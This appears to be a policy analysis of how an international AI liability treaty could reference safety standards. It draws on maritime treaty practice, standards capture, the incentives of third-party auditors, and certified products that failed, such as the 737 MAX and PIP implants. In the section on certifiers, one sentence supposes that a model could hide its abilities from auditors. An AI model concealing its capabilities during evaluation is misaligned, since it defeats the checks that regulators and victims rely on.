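By 1996 the Fund was faster, but it still waited until it was sure that each safety rule would enter into force. At the October meeting that added the 1995 amendments, the Assembly judged two other sets of amendments important but put off listing them because it could not yet tell whether they would enter into force (IOPC Funds (1996)). The ISM Code, which made shipping companies keep safety records, illustrates the delay. In May 1994 governments agreed to make it compulsory from July 1998. In September 1997 the Fund's director still thought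 it too early to list the Code, according to IOPC Funds' *Replacement of Instruments Enumerated in Article 5.3 of the 1971 Fund Convention* (1997). A decision in October 1998 could not have taken effect before April 1999, nine months after the Code became binding on tankers and almost five years after governments agreed to make it compulsory.

The Assembly also screened each amendment for relevance. In 1997 the director advised against listing new stability rules for passenger ships, which had little to do with oil spills. An AI treaty could screen amendments the same way, so that missing a new rule on labelling images would not strip a developer of protection over a hacking accident.

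The result was precise but hard to read. By May 1997, the entry for SOLAS named the 1974 convention, its 1978 protocol and eight resolutions, as IOPC Funds' *Amendment of Article 5.3 of the 1971 Fund Convention* (1996) shows.

The opt-out would be more dangerous in an AI treaty. When a government rejected an update to the oil list, its shipowners might keep a refund at the expense of the oil companies that financed the Fund. If Canada could reject the monitor requirement for its own developers, a Canadian developer could ignore the requirement and still be protected in a Jakarta court, and Indonesian victims would bear the consequences.

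### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, oversees SOLAS. Under the 1960 version of the convention, an amendment needed express acceptance from two-thirds of the member governments. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 got enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

The 1974 version began treating a government's silence as consent, a procedure called tacit acceptance. An amendment to most of the technical rules counts as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year, unless objections come from more than a third of the governments or from governments whose merchant fleets make up at least half the world's tonnage. IMO says that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

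The June 1996 SOLAS amendments, which covered subjects such as corrosion in ballast tanks, followed a typical timetable. Governments had until 1 January 1998 to object, and the amendments were due to take effect on 1 July 1998, about 25 months after adoption. A July 1996 amendment to the main treaty on pollution from ships took under 18 months. These periods run from the committee's vote, so they exclude any years spent drafting.

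Where governments kept the older method of express acceptance, even minor changes could stall. In 1995 IMO extended a zone with lighter loading rules to include one Australian port, Gladstone. Two-thirds of the members had to expressly accept the change, and two years later the Fund's director still could not tell whether it would ever take effect.

Governments have moved faster when they wanted to. In September 2000 they agreed a protocol to wind up the 1971 Fund Convention. Under the IOPC Funds text, the protocol counted as accepted after six months unless a third of the members objected, and it took effect three months later. A government that refused to be bound was treated as having left the convention, so no government could stay in the Fund under the old rules.

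### "Generally accepted" rules in the law of the sea

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea refers to outside standards without specifying an edition. Article 211 requires a country's pollution rules for its own ships to be at least as effective as "generally accepted international rules and standards" established through the competent international organisation or a diplomatic conference. When governments tighten those rules and ships around the world adopt them, the duty changes too, without an amendment to the convention.

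The convention does not define "generally accepted", and lawyers disagree about whether a country can be bound in this way by a rule it never ratified. In shipping the uncertainty is tolerable because countries with nearly all the world's merchant tonnage belong to SOLAS. AI has no equivalent treaty, so a court in Brasília might treat the European Code of Practice as generally accepted while a court in Jakarta chose ISO/IEC 42001, and the developer would learn which standard applied only after the accident. The phrase is better suited to judging whether a developer took reasonable care than to deciding whether its liability is capped.

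### How fast an AI standard would have to change

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow at that rate during each procedure.

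| Procedure | Time | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's minimum notice | 6 months | 3 times |
| Protocol winding up the Fund convention | 9 months | 6 times |
| Annual review | 12 months | 10 times |
| Fast IMO amendment | 18 months | 32 times |
| Fund's 1996 update | 23.5 months | About 90 times |

METR found that public models can now handle tasks in its newest set that would take a person up to 27 hours. If the length of task that models can handle keeps growing at the same rate, a model released 18 months later could do work that takes a person about five months full-time. Growth may slow, and handling tasks 32 times as long doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous. But tests written for models that handle day-long tasks could easily miss what a model can do on tasks that take months.

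Some proposals for an AI treaty already allow for changing standards. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want governments to meet at least once a year to review the amount of training computation above which their rules would apply, while Heim and Koessler think such limits may need revision as often as "every couple of months".

Rewriting the whole standard every quarter would be impractical. A level 2 audit takes months, so certificates would be out of date when they were issued. One solution is to update each part of the standard according to how quickly it goes out of date. Rules on who can stop a release could change every few years, while a short list of required tests could change several times a year.

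Drafters could also describe the result they want instead of the method. A requirement to "take effective steps to detect attacks split across many requests" will last longer than a specification for one kind of monitor. But the vaguer the requirement, the more a court has to decide for itself whether the developer met it, and the less useful a certificate is to the developer.

### The delayed European standards

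The EU AI Act shows that when a law depends on standards that do not yet exist, those standards may arrive late. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research note updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

Lawmakers then postponed the rules themselves, partly because the standards were missing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that most of the changes are cosmetic and that the EU has only gained more time.

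The first harmonised standard arrived in October 2026, 41 months after the request. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* identifies it as EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The others were still in development, and the Commission had not yet asked for any standard on general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. A liability treaty that depended on a European standard for frontier models would have none to refer to.

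The AI Act has a fallback that a treaty could copy. Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver standards, and developers that follow those specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would by following the bodies' standards.

The European system is static in form. The Commission lists a dated edition of a standard in the Union's Official Journal, and a later edition carries the presumption of conformity only after the Commission lists it too. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a listed standard is inadequate, the Commission can withdraw the listing. This keeps a public authority in charge of every change but adds a step.

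### Objections to outside standards in a treaty

Dynamic references let people outside a parliament change a law the parliament approved, so American federal agencies may not use them. When an agency incorporates a standard by reference, only the approved edition has legal force, and the agency must make a new rule to adopt a later edition.

In 2006 an American federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to a treaty. Environmental campaigners had asked it to enforce limits on a pesticide, methyl bromide, that the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had agreed at a later meeting. The court held that the limits were not law it could enforce, partly because treating them as law would raise serious constitutional problems. An American court might treat an AI treaty's updated standard the same way.

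Defenders of tacit acceptance reply that parliaments consented to the procedure when they approved the treaty, and that a government can still object to any amendment. SOLAS also confines the procedure to technical rules. Abashidze, in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, presents tacit acceptance as a way to keep up with the changing needs of shipping. This reply is reasonable for a government with a large maritime ministry, but weaker for a small country with nobody to read hundreds of pages on AI testing before the deadline, because its silence counts as consent. In the United States, Congress could meet the constitutional objection by requiring an agency to consider each new edition within a fixed time.

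There is good reason to let stricter editions of a standard take effect unless states object, but to require an express vote for more lenient ones. A stricter edition costs developers money, and they have lawyers and lobbyists to raise objections in time. A more lenient edition takes legal claims away from people who have not been hurt yet and do not know that they will be.

People should be able to read the rules that decide their rights, but many standards bodies, including ISO, fund their work by selling their documents. A hospital network suing for $40 million can afford a copy, but a researcher who published the text to show that it omitted monitors might be sued for copyright infringement.

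The EU's Court of Justice accepted much of this argument in March 2024. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal documents, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. It relied on the right of access to EU documents and did not decide whether copyright protected the standards. Six months earlier, an American appeals court had ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post standards incorporated into law, because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

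Neither ruling would bind courts elsewhere, so an AI treaty should list only standards that anyone can read and copy for free. Governments might then have to pay for the drafting, but the cost would be small compared with the sums at stake under the liability rules.

The remaining objection is that a private body would be making law. Its members could write rules that suit themselves, and outsiders may be unable to follow how they reached them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Under a static list, a private draft has no legal effect until governments vote for it. This gives some protection, but that protection is weak if officials cannot judge the text or have no alternative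 ready when they reject it.

### A model clause

The following clause combines the Fund's dated list with tacit acceptance. "Protection" means whatever benefit the treaty gives certified developers, and the Assembly is the meeting of member states. The time limits are examples.

1. The Annex shall list each safety standard by title and edition. It may list only standards that the public can read and copy without charge.
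2. The Assembly may list a new edition by a two-thirds vote. The edition takes effect after 120 days, unless more than a third of the member states object within 60 days. An objecting state may keep the previous edition, but only for damage on its own territory.
3. A change that removes or relaxes a requirement takes effect only after two-thirds of the member states have accepted it in writing.
4. For precautions that the developer could still take on the day of the incident, the court shall apply the edition then in effect. For all others, it shall apply the edition in effect when the developer released the model.
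5. A developer that meets a requirement in a newer published edition shall count as meeting the requirement it replaces, unless the newer one is more lenient.
6. If a listed test or safeguard stops working against a serious danger, the Technical Committee may suspend it on 14 days' notice and name an interim measure. A developer that has not adopted the measure by then loses its protection for later incidents involving that danger. The suspension lapses after six months unless the Assembly confirms it.
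7. A developer has no protection against a danger that the listed edition does not address, or if it knew or should have known that a required precaution had stopped working. The court shall then apply the ordinary law of liability.

Suppose the Assembly votes on 1 February 2028 to list the edition that requires the monitor, and the listing takes effect on 31 May. If the attackers strike on 15 June, a developer without the monitor has no protection, because it could still have installed one. If they strike on 15 May, the old edition applies, and the outcome depends on paragraph 7. The network would argue that the old edition did not address attacks split across many requests. The developer would reply that it addressed hacking, and that splitting requests is one way to hack. To avoid that dispute, the standard should list the methods of attack its drafters considered, and the developer should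 have to prove that the method used was among them.

The treatment of open-weight models is deliberately uneven. Under paragraph 4, a new edition that requires filtered training data would not affect a model already published, because nobody can filter its data afterwards. But the developer accepted, by publishing the weights, the risk that it could not add an interim measure to copies on other people's computers, so an emergency suspension under paragraph 6 would still end its protection.

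Paragraph 6 also gives a small committee considerable power. A mistaken suspension could expose every certified developer to new claims within two weeks, so the committee should have to publish its evidence. If the committee acted too late, paragraph 7 would still let victims sue a developer whose own logs showed that the safeguard had failed.

These exceptions make a certificate less valuable, and if they were broad enough, developers would stop applying for one. In the three-developer example, the medium developer sought immunity because a certificate cost it $50 million and doing nothing cost it $80 million. Immunity removed $40 million in expected damages. If paragraph 7 restored half of those damages, certification would cost the developer $70 million in all, and it would still apply. If paragraph 7 restored more than three-quarters of them, certification would cost more than $80 million,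 and the developer would not apply.

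## Industry influence over standards that carry legal protection

Governments that adopted the model clause would still depend on the people who draft each edition of the standard, many of whom would work for AI companies. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a developer that persuades a committee to drop a useless test has influenced the standard without capturing it.

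*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the industry does. All three conditions hold for frontier AI, and a liability shield would give developers another reason to try to capture the standard-setting process.

### What developers gain from a weaker standard

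Suppose that a developer without the $300,000 monitor from the hospital case has a 2 per cent chance each year of enabling a $40 million attack, and that the monitor would always stop it. A developer that expects to lose in court would face average damages of $800,000 a year without the monitor. It therefore buys the monitor whether or not the standard requires one, and gains nothing by persuading the committee to drop the requirement.

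If a certificate brings immunity, the developer buys the monitor only because the standard requires it. If the standards committee drops that requirement, the developer saves $300,000 a year at no legal risk, and the same is true of any other precaution the committee leaves out. Ten developers would save a total of $3 million a year, while hospitals as a group would lose an average of $8 million a year. Spread over 5,000 hospital networks, that loss is $1,600 each, too little to justify sending an engineer to committee meetings.

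Large developers might instead lobby for an expensive standard that smaller rivals could not meet, as in the older theory of capture. In the three-developer example, raising the cost of the standard from $50 million to $85 million would lead the medium developer to give up immunity, leaving it $30 million worse off. But the large developer would spend $35 million more, so the tactic would be profitable only if certification also brought in customers. Ball observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

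Most of the 17 policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Fifteen said companies gain influence by steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, and nine said they do so by controlling information. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose models, and the interviews record opinions about influence, which is hard to observe directly.

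In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles about major AI events for evidence of corporate capture. They identified 27 patterns of it, according to the University of Edinburgh’s *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, and compared the companies’ methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage is a reasonable guide to the methods companies try but a poor guide to how often they succeed, because journalists seldom write about lobbying that changed nothing.

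### Who writes the standard

Industry representatives on JTC 21, the European committee that drafts standards for the AI Act, are hard to count because the committee publishes no membership list and its code of conduct restricts what members may reveal about one another. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 apparent members through LinkedIn and other websites. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent. Academics and think tanks made up 16 per cent and civil society 9 per cent.

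The European Commission gave a different account in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry after the group complained. It cited a March 2025 committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. Yet the Commission had told the group a few months earlier that industry was still the majority. The questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public. The group's list also missed many members, since the Commission put the total at more than 200.

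How consultants are classified may explain part of the gap. If the 24 consultants count as independent experts, the share of people on the group's own list who do not represent companies rises from 45 to 62 per cent. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are independent or represent companies.

A headcount also doesn't show how the committee works. National standards bodies vote, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. A member of one national committee estimated that at most five people write the text.

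Funding is also uneven. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. The Commission gives the four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment about €4.2 million a year for work on all European standards, including those on AI. The two sums fund different activities, but they suggest how many experts each side could afford.

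The best evidence that companies influence the text of standards is a dispute about ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. According to a committee member who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, American technology companies pushed to use it as the European standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international version and was also editing the European one. The member objected that the international definition of risk would have let companies weigh harm to people against their own profit.

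The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because it covers risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risk to health, safety and rights. The committee had to work through the text line by line, and the dispute delayed the quality management standard by more than a year. An AI liability treaty would probably draw on ISO standards first, and it would have no public authority like the Commission to block weak ones unless governments created one.

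The European Ombudsman found no maladministration when she closed the inquiry in November 2026. She concluded that the standards undergo meaningful review before the Commission approves them. Her conclusion is reassuring about the final check, but who shapes the drafts remains unclear because the Commission holds no record of the experts' employers.

### Who pays the certifier

Even a strict standard gives little protection if developers can choose a lenient certifier. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions.

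The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, could decertify those that cheated, and barred audit firms from checking the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its auditor. Control plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

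The sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a random half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

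Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them only just below it. The new system cut these false readings by 80 per cent. Pollution fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives and not from the choice of firms.

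Duflo and colleagues cannot tell which of the four changes mattered most, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries. AI certification also lacks the reliable second measurement that the engineers in Gujarat had. A second team could discover that a certifier had skipped a test or misreported a score, but it would learn much less if the model hid its abilities from both teams.

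Dishonest certifiers could still do as much harm as poor tests. In the example of 1,000 models, honest certifiers with the better tests passed 20 dangerous models. Certifiers using the same tests but ignoring half the failures they found would pass 60, as many as honest certifiers with the weaker tests.

### Countries that host developers and certifiers

A government may weaken a standard on its companies' behalf. In the payments case, Canada, the developer's home country, suffers $1 billion of the $6 billion in losses, so a Canadian negotiator might count the whole cost of a new test but only a sixth of its benefit. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the US mission to the European Union sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, and that American companies were also pressing the Commission about it. In treaty talks, the United States and China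 could go further by threatening to stay out of the treaty.

Countries might compete to host lenient certifiers. Shipping has a long history of similar competition. The country where a merchant ship is registered, known as its flag state, is responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Countries such as Panama and Liberia register foreign-owned ships for a fee, so an owner who dislikes one country's inspectors can move to another's register.

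Suppose an island state licenses an AI certifier that charges $200,000 and never repeats a developer's tests. The island earns fees, and almost all the people at risk live elsewhere. If the treaty requires every member's courts to accept certificates from any other member, careful certifiers will lose clients to the one on the island.

Port states have partly solved the problem of lenient ship registers. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. The authorities also rank flags by their ships' detention records, and ships from badly ranked flags face more inspections. A lenient register therefore loses careful owners, who dislike delays. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which run two of the largest registers, have ranked well for years.

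An AI treaty could let countries where people use a model test it themselves. If a certified model failed a required test in Indonesia, Indonesia could stop recognising the certificate for later damage on its territory. The treaty body could publish certifiers' failure rates and suspend those with the highest rates.

Testing foreign AI models would be harder than inspecting ships. A tanker in port cannot leave without permission, and inspectors can see its hull, but foreign testers would normally see only a model's answers. They could find a missing safeguard but not a secret training run. Many countries also have no testing institute, so they would need to share one, as European ports share inspection records.

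### Reasons to think the danger is overstated

Companies hold much of the knowledge needed to write a good standard. The Commission argued that applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude every provider of AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is desirable. A committee without developers might have demanded a monitor that locked thousands of honest customers out of their accounts.

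Companies also disagree with each other, as when OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on the Illinois immunity bill. The company employees in Corporate Europe Observatory's count include people from Philips, which makes medical devices, and DEKRA, which tests products. Fewer than a quarter of them came from American companies. A company that builds a frontier model into its own products could face the claims if the model fails, so it may want strict rules for the model's developer. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management.

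Ball adds that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups, including lawyers, schools and media companies whose income AI threatens. Some would want rules that are too strict. This warning is fair for any single standards body, but Ball's alternative of competing private certifiers has the problem that Duflo and colleagues measured.

The strongest reply is that courts and insurers can correct a weak standard, provided that certified developers can still be held liable. Suppose the certificate creates only a presumption of care, and hospital networks overcome it in 60 per cent of cases by showing that the monitor was cheap. A developer without the monitor would then expect to pay $480,000 a year in liability. That is more than the monitor costs, so the developer would buy one even if its lobbyists had kept the requirement out of the standard. An insurer that paid those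 claims would have the same reason to require one. Immunity removes both checks, so capture matters much more under immunity than under a presumption.

### Remedies and what they cost

The Gujarat reforms could be applied to AI by having the treaty body collect the fees, assign certifiers at random and hire a second team to repeat a fifth of the audits. If a level 2 audit costs $1 million, the repeats would add about $200,000 to the average bill. Random assignment would also force a developer to show trade secrets to a firm it did not choose, perhaps one that works for a rival. With only a handful of qualified firms, excluding those with conflicts of interest might leave one candidate. Developers would start lobbying whoever ran the pool of certifiers.

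Making certifiers liable for careless work would reverse the approach of the FRONTIER Act, which would largely protect them. If victims could recover up to $50 million from a careless certifier, and each certificate had a 1 per cent chance of leading to such a claim, the expected cost would add up to $500,000 to a $1 million fee. Certifiers would need insurance, and some would refuse to certify unusual models. Liability would also not fix a weak standard, since a certifier that checks every listed requirement has done its job even if the list omits the monitor.

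Governments can address that problem by giving seats and votes to countries that would bear the losses but host no frontier developer, such as Brazil and Indonesia in the payments case. Under the model clause, such countries could block any relaxation of the standard if they made up more than a third of the members. This would slow drafting. It might also lead to excessive requirements, because these countries would pay little for precautions.

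Reserving seats on standards committees also does little if groups lack the experts to fill them. ECOS, an environmental group that the EU funds to take part in standards work, seems to follow JTC 21 without joining its technical discussions. An expert from another non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to documents. The treaty would therefore have to fund experts as well as reserve seats for them.

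Two cheaper rules would help. The committee could publish members' employers and consultants' clients, though this might deter some experts from joining. The treaty could also withdraw protection from a developer that hid relevant evidence from the committee. Brundage and colleagues describe safe harbours that exclude bad-faith cases, and this rule would extend that exclusion to the drafting of standards. The hospital's developer would lose its protection if it had argued that monitors were unnecessary while withholding logs that showed attackers splitting up their requests. Victims would need disclosure of the developer's files to prove that it had hidden evidence.

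Replacing immunity with a rebuttable presumption reduces what developers can gain from a weak standard, but it also makes certificates less attractive. In the hospital example, the developer buys the monitor voluntarily if victims can still recover more than 37.5 per cent of what they would have won without the certificate. On these invented figures, a presumption that left victims about half of their expected damages would be enough for the developer to buy the monitor, and the medium developer in the three-developer example would still apply for a certificate. Developers would then lobby over how much evidence a victim needs to rebut the presumption, so governments should set that threshold in the treaty rather than leave it to the standards committee.

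## Certified products that proved unsafe

A treaty that shields certified developers from liability will sometimes shield the developer of a dangerous model, so its drafters can learn from products that failed while they held valid certificates. The Boeing 737 MAX, the breast implants made by the French company PIP and the oil tanker Erika had all passed inspection. Victims could still sue at least one party in each case, and the courts had to decide how much legal weight to give the inspections.

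### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. It treated the aircraft as a new version of a model from 1967 and amended the existing certificate. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The cause was software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. That sensor gave false readings on both flights. The Indonesian crew counteracted the software more than 20 times before they lost control.

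Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* recounts that the FAA had delegated much of the work of approving the 737 Max to Boeing's own employees and sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, which the committee concluded had helped the company avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, according to Good Morning America. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the FAA's chief, Stephen Dickson, denied that the system was broken. But Boeing and the FAA also suggested that the certification had complied with the FAA's rules, which reflects poorly on those rules.

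Boeing bore most of the cost. In January 2021 it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $500 million to the victims' families, $1.77 billion to airlines and a fine of about $244 million. Later that year it accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the families gave up their claims to punitive damages. The FAA was much harder to sue, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1984 that the government is not liable for how the agency chooses to check a manufacturer's work.

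If the certificate had been conclusive, the families could have sued only the airlines. An airline that proved Boeing alone was at fault would have owed at most 113,100 SDR per passenger, the Montreal Convention's first-tier limit at the time. The certificate would also have protected Boeing from liability for the second crash, although by then FAA analysts had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

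### PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

Under the EU rules of the time, a company that sold high-risk medical devices had to hire a notified body, a certifier designated by a government. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its implants in March 2004, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. The design specified a medical silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, but from October 2002 PIP filled many implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel.

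Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that TÜV inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. By then it had sold nearly a million implants. Estimates put the number of victims at 400,000, most of them in Latin America. PIP's insurance cover was capped at €3 million, or about €460 for each victim the insurer paid, so thousands of women sought compensation from TÜV.

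Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued for €40,000. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in 2017 (*Judgment in Case C-219/15*). According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the court held that a notified body, or certifier, has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but must act if it sees evidence that a device may break the rules. The checks exist partly to protect patients, but EU law gives patients no right to damages, so whether a careless certifier is liable depends on national law.

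Schmitt lost in June 2017, when Germany's highest civil court held that nothing in her case showed that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before she received her implants.

The French courts had better evidence, because criminal investigators had gone through PIP's books. In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the three previous years together. It had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its records but left the Nusil figures accurate. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department that November. A surprise visit at that time would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

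In a second ruling on the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation described auditors who played down the problems they found, recommended that PIP keep its certificate and grew steadily closer to the company. It also held that women outside the EU could recover damages, because they too had trusted the European mark.

TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants, and that French criminal courts had found it to be a victim of the fraud. That is true, but the deception does not excuse auditors who failed to notice that PIP had bought no approved gel for a year.

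In 2013 a court in Toulon awarded each of the women an advance of about €3,000. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, which in theory obliged the women to repay €5.8 million. France's highest court reopened the case in 2018, and the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) found TÜV liable, admitting 13,456 claims and rejecting 6,205 as inadmissible. The 2023 rulings settled that TÜV was at fault but left the appeal court in Lyon to decide much of what it owed. A lawyer for the victims once put the total at €6 billion, or €15,000 each for 400,000 women. That is more than twice the TÜV Rheinland group's annual revenue, so a certifier too can be unable to pay the damages it owes.

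### The Erika

The Italian classification society RINA had certified the tanker Erika, which broke apart off Brittany in December 1999. According to ITIC, an insurer of maritime businesses, experts in the French proceedings found corrosion well beyond what a classification society should accept and concluded that RINA should have detected it in its surveys that year. The trial court found that RINA had renewed the ship's certificate hastily and under commercial pressure.

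The 1992 oil pollution convention directs claims to the shipowner and shields several others who work on or for the ship, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. In September 2012 France's highest court convicted RINA, the oil company Total, and individuals from the owner and the management company. It held that none of them could use the shield, according to Gard, a marine insurer. Total had blamed the owner and RINA for the ship's certificate (The Maritime Executive's *French Oil Company Guilty But Not Responsible for ERIKA oil Spill* (2011)). An appeal court had spared Total from civil liability because it found Total's own checks on the ship merely negligent, but the highest court overturned that finding, according to the CMI Database. Relying on the certificate therefore did not protect Total either.

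The French courts awarded €203.8 million, including €4.3 million for harm to nature itself (IOPC Funds, 2019). ITIC puts the total damage at roughly €500 million and RINA's payment at €35.8 million.

Spain was less successful against the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the tanker Prestige. It sued the bureau in New York and lost its appeal in 2012 because it could not show that the bureau had been reckless. As in the PIP case, the certifier's liability depended heavily on which country's courts heard the claim. An AI treaty that made certificates valid everywhere would also have to set a single liability rule for certifiers.

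### Why a certificate should not end the case

The PIP case supports the American view that safety rules are only minimums. European rules did not require TÜV to make unannounced visits to a factory that gave no cause for suspicion, so a certifier could follow them and still miss a fraud that any surprise visit would have exposed. The EU made unannounced audits compulsory years after the women received their implants.

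Manufacturers also know things that certifiers do not. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. AI developers similarly know more about their systems than their auditors do.

Lawsuits can bring such facts out, but the three failures are only limited evidence of this. Crash investigators, health inspectors and a shipwreck revealed the dangers, and criminal investigators found the missing gel. The litigation mainly established who should have noticed. A better example is the faulty ignition switch in General Motors cars, which could cut the engine and disable the airbags. The American road safety regulator had twice decided against a formal investigation. An engineer working for the family of a woman who died in 2010 then compared switches from different years and found that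 the company had changed the part without changing its number. General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation scheme accepted claims for 124 deaths. If compliance with federal standards had blocked the family's lawsuit, nobody would have hired the engineer to examine the switches.

### The case for protection

Judges and juries already know that harm occurred when they decide whether a precaution was necessary. In a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, people decided whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Only 24 per cent of those who judged the choice in advance thought the precaution necessary, compared with 57 per cent of those who knew that a flood had followed. The evidence about the risk was otherwise the same. Knowing the outcome might similarly make a jury in the hospital case more likely to think the missing monitor was necessary.

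A regulator also considers the people a product helps. A heart device that fails in one patient in a thousand may save dozens of the others, but only the patient whose device failed comes to court. Similarly, if a developer left out a monitor because it locked out honest customers, a court would hear from the hospital harmed as a result but not from the customers who kept their access.

Lawsuits can drive a safe product off the market. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, was withdrawn from the American market in 1983 because its maker could no longer bear the cost of claims that it caused birth defects. The scientific evidence did not support the claims, and the maker won most of the cases. The US Food and Drug Administration did not approve the same combination of ingredients again until 2013, so pregnant women in the United States had no approved drug for morning sickness for 30 years.

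Litigation is also expensive. The legal scholars Polinsky and Shavell argued in 2010 that each dollar of compensation in product cases costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. For widely sold products that regulators and customers already watch closely, they doubted that the extra safety from liability was worth the expense. Shavell, whose earlier model favoured combining liability with regulation, was thus willing to drop liability where other pressures on producers are strong, but few of those pressures yet exist for frontier models.

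### American rules for devices, drugs and vaccines

American law gives makers of medical devices more protection from lawsuits when the federal review was more thorough. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), which arose after a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery, the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks state-law claims that its design or warnings were inadequate. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for such a device, and the Court did not want juries to reopen the agency's decisions. Patients may still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements. Most devices reach the market by a quicker route, in which the FDA mainly checks whether they resemble an existing product, and approval by that route generally does not block claims.

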